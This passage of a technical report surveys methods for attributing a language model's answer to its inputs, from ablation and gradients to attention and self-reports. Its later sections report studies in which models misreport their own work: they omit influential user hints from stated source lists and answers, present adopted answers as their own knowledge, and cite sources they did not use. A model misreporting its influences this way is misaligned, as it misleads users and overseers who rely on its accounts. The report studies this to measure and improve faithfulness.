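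The staff can combine storage with repetition by running each of the eight combinations 20 times, for 160 runs in total, and storing the share of answers that say "30 days". They should use the shares rather than their logarithms, because zero has no logarithm. If the shares matched the true probabilities, pages A and B would each score 0.425 and page C, the shipping page, would score 0. In practice, page C's score would have a standard error of about 0.045, so a score of 0.04 would be no reason to suspect it.

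Naudot and colleagues illustrated their analysis with GPT-4.1 mini, which had to name an illness from a list of 4 to 10 symptoms. Scores based on stored results stayed closest to ordinary Shapley values for every number of symptoms, while leave-one-out scores varied in how well they agreed with those values. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because the reference values were random too.

### Training a surrogate in advance

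LIME and ContextCite fit a new surrogate for every answer. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train one in advance for a particular model and kind of task. They collect prompts and responses from the model and train a small network to assign a number, called an energy, that is low for sentences that belong together and higher for mismatched ones. A second network then learns to pick the few prompt sentences that best fit a chosen sentence of the response. After training, they can explain an answer without running the language model again.

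Rezaee and colleagues tested the selections by having models write biographies from lists of facts. They compared how well the model reproduced a target sentence from the selected facts alone with how well it did so without them, so a bigger gap means a better selection. Their trained surrogate was clearly better than random selection but less accurate than a text-only version of LIME. On their main measure, whether the new text implied the target sentence, the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B were 0.108 for the surrogate, 0.131 for LIME and −0.244 for random selection. For Gemma-2-9B they were 0.228, 0.250 and −0.283. LIME's lead was larger when they measured the log-probability of the target sentence, where the gap for Llama was 0.421 with LIME and 0.124 with the surrogate.

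A more basic reason for caution is that the surrogate learns mostly from answers the model wrote to complete prompts, and it explains a new answer without removing anything from the prompt. Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational, not causal. If the shop's model had written "30 days" from in-weight knowledge, page A would still fit the answer well, and the surrogate could well select it. Its output is therefore closer to corroborative attribution than ablation scores are. The staff could use that output to choose which page to remove first.

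### Comparing the number of runs

The table estimates how many runs each method would need to explain one statement from a context of 98 sentences.

| Method | Runs of the model | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Trained surrogate | 0 | 20,000 runs beforehand for training |
| Hierarchical leave-one-out | 30 | 14 paragraphs of 7 sentences, of which 2 remain |
| ContextCite | 32 | Few sentences matter |
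| TracLLM | Up to 55 | Looks for 5 sentences, scores groups by leave-one-out |
| Leave-one-out | 99 | – |
| Sliding-window Shapley | 768 | Window of 3 sentences |
| C-LIME | 980 | 10 ablations per sentence |
| LIME | 1,000 | The limit that Rezaee and colleagues set |
| Sampled Shapley | About 98 per order | – |
| Exact Shapley | About 3 × 10²⁹ | One stored result per combination |

These figures, except the one for the trained surrogate, assume that one run gives a usable number, as it does with log-probabilities. If the provider returns only text and the staff generate 20 answers per version, ContextCite needs 640 runs and leave-one-out needs 1,980. ContextCite removes about half the context each time, so its prompts are shorter. It can also send them all at once, whereas TracLLM has to finish each round before starting the next.

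Rezaee and colleagues calculate that their surrogate needs fewer total runs than LIME after 20 prompts, with LIME using 1,000 runs per prompt. Their prompts averaged about 15 sentences. Leave-one-out with 20 answers per version would take 320 runs for such a prompt, so the surrogate would save runs over leave-one-out only after 63 prompts. The surrogate could still suit a company that audits thousands of similar answers, if the company confirms important findings by removing the selected sentences.

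For one complaint about three pages, the staff can test every combination of pages A, B and C, so they don't need an approximation. This takes eight runs with log-probabilities, or 160 with text alone. The results show that correcting only one of the returns pages would leave the wrong answer in place.

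## Gradients, attention and other readings of the model's internals

The methods in the previous section change the prompt and measure how the answer changes, so most of them need many runs of the model. An analyst who has the model's weights can also use values computed inside the model. Some methods that use these values score all 6,140 tokens of the logged prompt in a single forward and backward pass. They are usually faster than ablation, but their scores are harder to interpret. In this section, we assume that the shop runs an open model on its own hardware.

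### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. A token can't change by a tiny amount, so a gradient method computes how much the log-probability of "30" would rise or fall with a tiny change in each number in the token's embedding. The software then combines the values for each token into one score, as Miglani and colleagues explain.

In a linear model, an input's contribution is its value multiplied by its coefficient. For deep networks, analysts often use the gradient as the coefficient, a method called gradient times input. The result is reliable only if the model is almost linear between the real prompt and the prompt it is compared with. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that people usually want to know the effect of removing a passage, which is a large change, and that ordinary training does nothing to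 make a model linear over changes that large.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the problem with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. As x rises from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0 and x gets no credit, although raising x from 0 to 2 raised f from 0 to 1.

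Pages A and B can create the same kind of flat stretch. The previous section gave the log-probability of "30 days" as −2.30 + 2.20a + 2.20b − 2.14ab, where a and b are 1 if the page is in the prompt and 0 if not. If the formula also held for partly present pages, the gradient for a would be 2.20 − 2.14b, which is about 0.05 when page B is fully present. Page A got the same low score from leave-one-out, for the same reason.

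### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients to deal with flat functions. The method starts from a baseline x′, such as embeddings of zeros, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. It averages the gradient over the whole line instead of measuring it only at the end. The attribution for input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. For the flat function above, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the full change in f.

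The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. For example, if f = x₁x₂, the input is (2, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0), the gradient for x₁ is x₂, which rises steadily from 0 to 3 along the line and averages 1.5. Multiplying by 2 gives x₁ an attribution of 3. The gradient for x₂ averages 1, and multiplying by 3 gives x₂ an attribution of 3. The total is 6, which equals f(x) − f(x′). Gradient times input gives 2 × 3 = 6 for x₁ and 3 × 2 = 6 for x₂, for a total of 12, because it counts the product twice.

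The same thing happens with the two returns pages, if the formulas from the previous section hold for partly present pages.

| Score for each page | Pages repeat each other | Pages need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.05 | 2.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| Joint effect of both pages | 2.25 | 2.20 |

Gradient times input matches leave-one-out here, and integrated gradients match the Shapley values, but only because the formulas are simple. Sundararajan and his co-authors show that integrated gradients and Shapley values differ for the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. On the straight line from the baseline to (1, 3), x₁ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients assign it the whole change. Shapley values assign half to each input. Sundararajan and his co-authors call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

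They also prove that integrated gradients are the only method based on a path from baseline to input that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Sarpong and Commey caution that such proofs fix the type of method in advance and so don't show that integrated gradients are right in general. In a language model, the straight line from baseline to input also passes through embeddings that don't correspond to any real token. Nguyen mentions two variants that follow other paths and produce different scores.

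Software can't compute the integral exactly, so it adds up gradients at a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues considered 20 to 300 gradient calculations enough. With five steps and the gradient taken at the end of each, x₁ and x₂ in the product example would each get 3.6, for a total of 7.2, which is 20 percent too high. With 50 steps the error falls to 2 percent. An analyst can check any result by comparing the sum of the attributions with what they should add up to.

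### When the attributions don't add up

Using more steps doesn't always make integrated gradients more accurate. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which sub-networks, called experts, process each token. As the embeddings move from the baseline to the real input, the router can switch experts, which makes the output jump. Gradients don't capture these jumps. For example, if a function stayed at 0 for the first half of the line, then jumped to 5 and stayed there, its gradient would be 0 on both sides of the jump, and the attributions would miss the entire change.

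Nguyen measured the resulting error on 60 questions with OLMoE-1B-7B, the mixture-of-experts model from his earlier experiment. He compared ordinary integrated gradients with a version that froze the routing, so that every step used the experts the router had selected for the real input. The table shows the median difference between the sum of the attributions and the true change, as a share of that change.

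| Steps | Routing recomputed at each step | Routing frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | – |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

On a linear model, where the method should be exact, Nguyen's software had almost no error, so a programming mistake is an unlikely cause. Freezing the routing lowered the error on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 at 200, which is good evidence that the jumps cause much of the error. But some error remained with the routing frozen, and brief tests on two other mixture-of-experts models gave less clear results. With the routing frozen, the scores describe a model that can't switch experts when its input changes, so the analyst should list the routing among the things she held fixed, as the Attribution Contract requires.

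The rankings still had some use despite large completeness errors. In deletion tests, which remove the highest-scoring tokens to see whether the output changes, Nguyen's rankings beat random ones on 91 percent of the output tokens he tested. When he instead revealed the highest-scoring tokens first, his rankings beat random ones on 78 percent. The size of the completeness error correlated only weakly with how far a ranking beat random (−0.26 and −0.22).

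Attributions only need to beat a random order to help the staff choose which passages to remove first. Reporting amounts takes more care, because if the attributions miss half of the change in the score, the staff can't say that page A accounts for 40 percent of it. For a model without expert routing, they can add steps and check whether the error shrinks.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the inputs without following a path from a baseline. Researchers introduced it in 2015 to score how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's output. It starts with the output score, such as the logit of "30", and works backwards one layer at a time. Each unit passes its share of the score, called its relevance, to the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance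 of 8, they receive 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same at every layer, whereas gradients can shrink or explode on the way back through a deep model, as *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) notes.

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, complicate this procedure. Their attention layers multiply information from each earlier token by a weight, and the proportional rule doesn't specify how to divide relevance between the two factors. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted the method to transformers but didn't trace relevance all the way back to the input, because the goal was to score attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer). According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions also skipped parts of the network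 outside the attention layers.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two later versions of LRP. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the information from the tokens. AttnLRP gives half the relevance to the weights and half to the information, then traces the first half back to the calculations that produced the weights. For x₁x₂ = 6, an equal split gives each factor 3, as integrated gradients does.

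With three factors, the result of an equal split depends on the order of multiplication. You et al. use the example x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the product is 24. The last column was calculated for this report using the integrated gradients formula with a baseline of zero.

| Input | Relevance, computed as (x₁x₂)x₃ | Relevance, computed as x₁(x₂x₃) | Leave-one-out | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
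| x₁ = 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 8 |
| x₂ = 3 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 8 |
| x₃ = 4 | 12 | 6 | 24 | 8 |

Relevance propagation can produce different relevance scores for two programs that return the same answer for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues criticised it for this in 2017, and You and colleagues prove that AttnLRP still has the problem.

AttnLRP's developers found that it outperformed CP-LRP in tests that delete or insert high-scoring inputs. But You et al. found that CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out when BERT, an older language model, classified film reviews. Treating the weights as constants helped most in the middle and late layers. Agreement with leave-one-out is a poor guide when sources repeat each other, as pages A and B do.

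AttnLRP is still practical for long prompts because it takes one backward pass with modified gradients. Tan and colleagues applied it to agent tasks averaging 12,374 tokens, about twice the length of the shop's logged prompt. The main inconvenience is that each type of layer needs its own rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) reduces this work by applying rules to the basic operations that machine-learning software already records to compute gradients.

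### Attention weights

When a transformer processes a token, each attention head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and the weights add up to 1. If a head gives "30" on page A a weight of 0.8 just before the model writes "30", that suggests but doesn't establish that page A supplied the figure.

But a weight shows only how much of a token's value the head takes, and some values are small. A token with weight 0.9 and value 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with weight 0.1 and value 5 contributes 0.5. Many heads also put large weights on the marker at the start of the text, which has no content. And in later layers, the position above "30" already contains information from other tokens. Attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers to trace information back to the input, but You et al. point out that it still ignores the values and the rest of the network.

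In 2019, researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace found that the weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and that they could often change the weights a great deal without much effect on the output. Serrano and Smith set weights to zero and found that larger weights predicted larger effects, but gradients predicted the effects better. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. For finding what drove an output, the relevant test is whether attention predicts the effect of removing a source.

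The ContextCite study ran that test on text in a model's context. Averaging the attention weights over all heads worked nearly as well as ContextCite for some models and very badly for others. An analyst can't tell from the weights alone which kind of model she has, so she would have to run some ablations.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, suggest that averaging over heads fails because different heads have different functions. They gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model, a report of an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head focused on the numbers 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of his three field goals. Two others focused on words that seemed unrelated to the question. An apparently arbitrary word had the highest average score across all heads.

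Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head:

1. Collect 2,000 examples of prompts and answers from the model.
2. For each example, remove random parts of the prompt 32 times and re-score the answer.
3. Record how much attention every head paid to each part of the prompt.
4. Find the coefficient for each head that makes the weighted attention predict the effects of the removals as well as possible.
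5. To explain a new answer, multiply each head's attention to a source by the head's coefficient and add up the results.

In tests on three small open models, AT2 performed about as well as fitting a new surrogate model to many ablations for each answer, and better than average attention or gradients. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from general examples worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

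Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model, as many as ContextCite would need to explain 2,000 answers at 32 runs each. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of a single run. AT2 therefore suits a company that explains many answers, but isn't worth training to explain just one. Its advantage over the text-based surrogate in the previous section is that it uses what the model attended to while writing the answer being explained.

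Attention can also be mapped visually in text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, where attention layers link each region of the developing picture to the words of the prompt. An analyst can average the weights for one word over layers and steps, then lay them over the finished picture as a heat map. For "a red shoe on a wooden table", the map for "shoe" should mostly cover the shoe. Like attention in text, the map shows where the model used a word but not what the picture would look like without it. To find that out, the analyst can delete the word and generate the picture again from the same random starting noise.

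### Combining attention with gradients

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) presents Grad-ELLM, which is also meant to correct the weaknesses of raw attention. For each earlier token, Grad-ELLM multiplies the attention to that token by the information the token supplies, and by the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to that information. It sets negative results to zero and combines the rest across layers. A token that receives much attention but doesn't affect the next token should therefore score low. Because negative results are set to zero, Grad-ELLM can't identify text that made "30" less likely, such as an instruction to check the date of a page.

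Huang and Chan tested Grad-ELLM on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with two measures. One removes high-scoring words and the other keeps them, and both hold the expected number of words removed or kept equal across methods. On removal, Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, but its lead varied. It scored 0.919 on one model, against 0.887 for the runner-up and 0.779 for random scores. On the other it scored 0.520, against 0.517 for the runner-up and 0.499 for random scores.

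Even the larger lead depends on a single dataset, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Averaged over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM scored about 0.55 on that model and raw attention about 0.57. When the test kept high-scoring words, no method was clearly best, and Grad-ELLM did slightly worse on average than gradient times input on both models.

These methods did not always beat random scores, which is a reason for caution about the whole group. On the removal measure, raw attention did slightly worse than random on one model, and gradient times input did slightly worse on the other. Huang and Chan report that most methods beat random scores only when the target share of retained words was above half. They don't know whether the methods rank the top words badly or the models need more of the surrounding text to do the task.

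### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is meant to show the steps between page A and "30", which input scores leave out. Its nodes are input tokens, internal states of the model and the output token, and its links show how much each node contributed to later ones.

The graphs that Anthropic published in 2025 use features as the internal nodes. To find features, researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate part of the model while using only a few of the transcoder's many units at a time. These units are the features. Each often responds to one recognisable idea, and researchers label it with that idea. In a graph for the returns answer, one route might run from "30 days" on page A through a feature for stated deadlines to the output. Another might run from the customer's question through a feature for typical shop policies. The relative strength of the routes would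 suggest how much of the answer came from the page and how much from training, which scores for the pages alone can't show directly.

Tan and colleagues note that these graphs take a lot of computation, usually work only for short prompts and require an expert to read them, and that each model needs its own transcoder. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites findings that retraining sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders, from a different random start produces different features, and that random versions do as well as trained ones on some tests. A convincing label for a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the idea it names.

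Tan and colleagues use AttnLRP to build a coarser graph for long prompts. Each node is the model's whole internal state for one token at one layer, so no transcoder is needed. Tracing every link separately would take too many backward passes, so they process many nodes together and drop those with little relevance. The graph can show at which layer and position the preference for a wrong token arose, but its nodes have no labels, so the analyst still has to work out what each state represents. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) extends the search from a model's internal representations to its weights.

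An analyst can test a route in a graph by intervening on it. In activation patching, she runs the model on two versions of the prompt, copies an internal state from one run into the other and checks whether the output changes. Tan and colleagues warn that a suitable pair of prompts is often hard to construct for real failures. The returns case is easier because the staff can change "30" to "14" on both pages. If copying the state above "30" from the original run into the corrected one restores the wrong answer, that state carries the figure.

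### Models built for attribution

Guide Labs described its Steerling-8B model in August 2026. The company argues that methods applied after training look for structure that ordinary training never created, so it builds that structure into the model. For any part of an answer, Steerling-8B can list the input tokens that affected it, the concepts that contributed to it and the training texts most similar to it.

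An analyst scores an input token by replacing it with the mask token that Steerling-8B learned to treat as missing text and measuring how far the output's logit falls.

The concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 that Guide Labs used to label its training text. Just before the output, Steerling-8B expresses its internal state as a sum of concepts and a remainder, so each logit is also an exact sum:

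logit of a token = contributions of all concepts + remainder

Attribution to concepts therefore needs no approximation, and an analyst can weaken a concept and see what changes. But an exact sum doesn't guarantee accurate labels. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also contains information about gender. The concept's calculated contribution would be correct, but the label would mislead readers. The list of training texts shows only which texts the model represents similarly to its output, not which ones led it to write that output.

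Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B, claims that the model comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Nguyen, who works at Guide Labs, tested integrated gradients on the version trained to follow instructions. The completeness error generally fell as he added steps, reaching 13 percent at 2,048 steps, which is better than the result on OLMoE but still far from exact.

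The shop couldn't use any of this to explain an answer that another model had already given. Switching to Steerling-8B would give it a sounder baseline for future complaints. But masking one source at a time is still leave-one-out, so the staff would have to mask pages A and B together.

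## Asking the model which inputs it used

Asking the model takes one extra instruction, while ablation takes many runs and the methods in the previous section need the model's weights. The shop could tell its assistant to end each answer with a list of the inputs it relied on, to cite a page after every sentence, or to write out its reasoning before answering. The list, the citations and the written reasoning are all self-reports, meaning the model's own statements of which inputs it used.

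A model generates a self-report the same way it generates any other text, without removing page A and checking whether the answer is still "30 days". "I relied on page A" is therefore at best a prediction of what an ablation would show. A readable, persuasive explanation can still misrepresent how the model reached its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find coherent, from faithful ones, which reflect the model's actual process.

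### Stated lists of inputs

In October 2026, Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested eleven commercial models on 1,708 quiz questions (*Did the Model Use That?*, 2026). Each question came with a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure", once with a correct X and once with a wrong one. In the prompt, they told the model to end with a line beginning "RELIED ON:", followed by any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none".

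To find out whether a suggestion had mattered, the researchers asked the model the same question four more times without it, then sorted the cases:

- The suggestion was influential if the model had given the suggested answer and at most one of the four new answers matched it.
- It was non-influential if the model had given a different answer, or if at least three of the new answers matched the suggestion anyway.
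- If the model had given the suggested answer and exactly two new answers matched it, they left the case out.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of influential suggestions that the model named and the share of non-influential suggestions that it didn't name. A model scores 0.50 if it always names the suggestion, never names it, or guesses at random.

| Model | Named when influential | Named when non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
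|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 5% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 nano | 20% | 9% | 0.56 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 16% | 3% | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 3% | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

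Nine of the eleven models named between 1 and 31 percent of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 named a larger share, but they also named many suggestions that had not changed their answers. When the final line named nothing, the rest of the response disclosed the influence in at most 3 percent of the cases where a suggestion had changed the answer.

The rates come from 126 to 396 influential cases per model, mostly questions about common misconceptions, because wrong suggestions seldom changed these models' answers to ordinary trivia. The instruction is also ambiguous, since "depends on" can mean several things. Zhou and colleagues tried a stricter wording on three open models, asking only for information that would have changed the answer if it had been missing. It helped one model slightly and didn't help the other two. They didn't try it on the commercial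 models, so a better prompt might still help there.

How reliably a model names one kind of input is a poor guide to how reliably it names another. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 8 percent of influential user suggestions, but when the researchers put an answer key in the system prompt, it named the key in 92 percent of the 40 cases where the key was influential, and never when the key had made no difference. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini never named the key, although it changed GPT-5's answers 8 times and GPT-5 mini's 14 times. A shop that wanted to rely on a model's list of its inputs would have to test its own model with retrieved pages.

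### Training a model to report influence

Zhou and colleagues also developed a training method called CREDIT (Counterfactual Relabeling for Dependence on Information Training). It needs no human labels:

1. The model answers questions that come with a piece of outside information, and ends each answer with a "RELIED ON" line. The information is a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI system's answer.
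2. Four new answers without the information show whether it was influential.
3. The software replaces only the final line. For an influential suggestion, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". For a non-influential one, the new line is "RELIED ON: none".
4. The researchers train the model on its own responses with the corrected lines.

The table gives balanced accuracy for user suggestions on a test set of 105 trivia questions and on the 1,708 questions that the commercial models answered.

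| Model | 105 questions, before | 105 questions, after | 1,708 questions, before | 1,708 questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

After training, all four small models score well above the best commercial model's 0.66, though the commercial models had no training for this task. When the researchers shuffled the corrected lines among the examples, Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.50, so the improvement comes from the labels, not from practice in writing the line.

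The overall scores overstate how well the method works. A rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it needs no training and scores 0.76 to 0.89 for the three main models, because a model seldom gives a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced it. Agreement is visible without asking the model, so it is more useful to know whether the model would have given the same answer anyway. Among answers that agree with the suggestion, the rule scores exactly 0.50 and the trained models score between 0.67 and 0.82, which is a real but moderate ability.

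Across six types of information, Qwen3-8B with CREDIT still made 339 errors in 2,121 responses, about one in six. Annotators examined 50 omissions and 50 false attributions. In 32 of the omissions, the model presented an answer it had adopted from the information provided as its own knowledge. For example, when asked without a suggestion which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*, it answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times. When a user suggested J.R. Ewing, it gave that answer and reported that it had relied on nothing. In 48 of the false attributions, the model credited information it hadn't needed. For example, it reported that it had needed the user's help to give the number of houses in a game of Monopoly, but it answered correctly, 32, all four times without the suggestion.

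Training on only one type of information can worsen a model's reports about other types. After training on user suggestions alone, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy for tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Even the full training barely helped with notes in the system prompt, and the trained model omitted 72 percent of the influential notes.

The results for retrieved passages are closer to the shop's case. Before training, on science questions with passages that argue for a wrong answer, Qwen3-8B named the passage in 98 percent of cases where it influenced the answer and 65 percent of cases where it didn't. After training, those rates fell to 86 to 92 percent and 21 to 38 percent, respectively, depending on the training run.

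The labels come from removing one input at a time, so, like leave-one-out, they miss repeated pages such as A and B. If page A were removed, there would be about a 95 percent chance that at least three of four new answers still said "30 days", so page A would count as non-influential, and so would page B. A model that reported "none" would be right by this definition. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that inputs that matter only in combination have to be tested together. When their own prompts contained several pieces of information, the pieces contradicted each other.

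### Why training the reasoning didn't change the report

An older approach trains a model to acknowledge influences in its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues tested this approach for comparison. In each training example where the user's suggestion influenced the answer, they added a sentence to the reasoning saying so. Qwen3-8B learned to write such sentences, and its reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but its final "RELIED ON" line stayed at 0.50.

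The researchers repeated the training without the model's original final line, which usually said "none" even in influential cases and might have taught the model to write "none". The reasoning scored 0.73, but the final line again scored 0.50, naming none of 52 influential suggestions. This rules out the original line as the explanation but doesn't identify another. The result suggests that a model can learn what to write in its reasoning without learning to include it in the answer.

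The model's reasoning often contains a draft of its final line. After CREDIT training, the two contradicted each other in 26 percent of responses with a draft, up from 2 percent before. In one case, a tag in the prompt gave Fidel Castro, instead of Leon Trotsky, as the leader whom Ramón Mercader assassinated. The model named the tag as its source in its reasoning but wrote "none" in its final line.

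### Citations

A citation gives the reader a source for checking a statement (corroborative attribution). Readers may also assume that the model drew the statement from that source (contributive attribution), but it may not have. Some systems write the whole answer before searching for supporting text, so their citations can't show what the model used.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make it. A citation is correct but not faithful if the model answered from knowledge stored in its weights and then picked a document that agreed. The paper calls this post-rationalization.

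To test whether a model's citations show which documents it used, one study copied a few words from the model's answer into another document and ran the model again. Command R+, a model built to answer with citations, cited the altered document for those words in up to 57 percent of cases. That figure comes from one model and one type of document, and the study had no control runs.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) added the controls and used the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still in its context.

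Planted words moved the citation in 9 to 15 percent of cited sentences on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 3 percent on a set based on web pages. The controls mattered most when the model had already cited the altered passage for another sentence. The model cited such passages somewhere in its answer in 79 to 90 percent of runs, but it had cited all of them before the words were planted, so the high rate doesn't show that the planted words attracted the citations.

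Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on one dataset. The rewards depended on the answer and, for one agent, on steps in the search, so a wrong citation did not lower the reward.

These rates measure how often a few planted words can move a citation, not how often ordinary citations name an unused source. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that a model citing the altered passage may be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the passage does contain the words. The test does show that some citations follow matching words even when the passage gives no answer. In the shop's case, the model might cite page B only because it contains "30 days".

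### Training citations with ablation scores

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use ablation to teach a model which sentences to cite. For a statement r, the full context C and the cited text E, they score a citation by

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The first term is high if the cited text is sufficient for the statement. The second term is low if the cited text is necessary, so subtracting this term raises the reward. With the probabilities from the ablation section, the possible citations for "30 days" score as follows.

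| Cited pages | Log-probability with only these pages | Log-probability without them | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0 |
| A and B | −0.05 | −2.30 | 2.25 |
| A, B and C | −0.05 | −2.30 | 2.25 |
| C | −2.30 | −0.05 | −2.25 |

The reward favours citing both returns pages, which leave-one-out would have missed. But it doesn't penalise adding the irrelevant page C, so SelfCite also rejects candidates that cite more than 384 tokens, unless the cited text comes from a single sentence.

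For each statement, the software samples ten candidate citations and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chuang and colleagues then train the model to prefer these citations to its original ones, so that it cites better without the extra sampling. The selected citations tend to be longer, so the model could learn merely to cite more text. To prevent this, the researchers pad the shorter original citations with random nearby sentences. In a test without the padding, the average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens, and citation quality on one dataset fell below its level before this training.

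On a benchmark of questions about long documents, training raised the citation score from 73.8 to 77.9, and the score reached 79.1 when the trained model also chose among ten candidates. GPT-4o judges how fully the cited text supports each statement and how much of the cited text is relevant, and the score combines the two. The score therefore measures corroboration, although the training rewards contribution. The gain shows that citations chosen by ablation also tend to support their statements better, but it doesn't show how often the cited text is what the model used.

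### Written reasoning

A model's reasoning text may mention an input that its answer omits. Researchers usually test for this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in its reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this work to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues found that suggested answers swayed models even when their reasoning never mentioned the suggestions. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

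Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion, an earlier answer or a leaked answer key. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. The rate also varied by kind of hint and was only 35.5 percent for hints based on an earlier answer.

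*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a second analysis of the same experiment, compares the reasoning with the answer a user would see. It covers 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

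The answer left out the hint in two thirds of cases, and the reasoning left it out in about one in eight. These rates varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 answers.

The 88 percent figure for reasoning probably overstates how often the models acknowledged the hint's influence. Young searched for keywords such as "professor", "source" or "pattern", but a text can contain these words without stating that the hint affected the answer. The search can also miss a paraphrase. Three ways of classifying nearly the same set of cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the results depend heavily on the method. This analysis also counted every answer that matched the hint as influenced by it, though some of the models may have chosen the same wrong answer without the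 hint.

Hint studies like these also can't detect false attributions. They count only cases in which the model followed the hint, so a model that mentioned every hint would get a perfect score. GPT-5 mini credits most suggestions, so it would appear honest on this measure.

### When a self-report is useful

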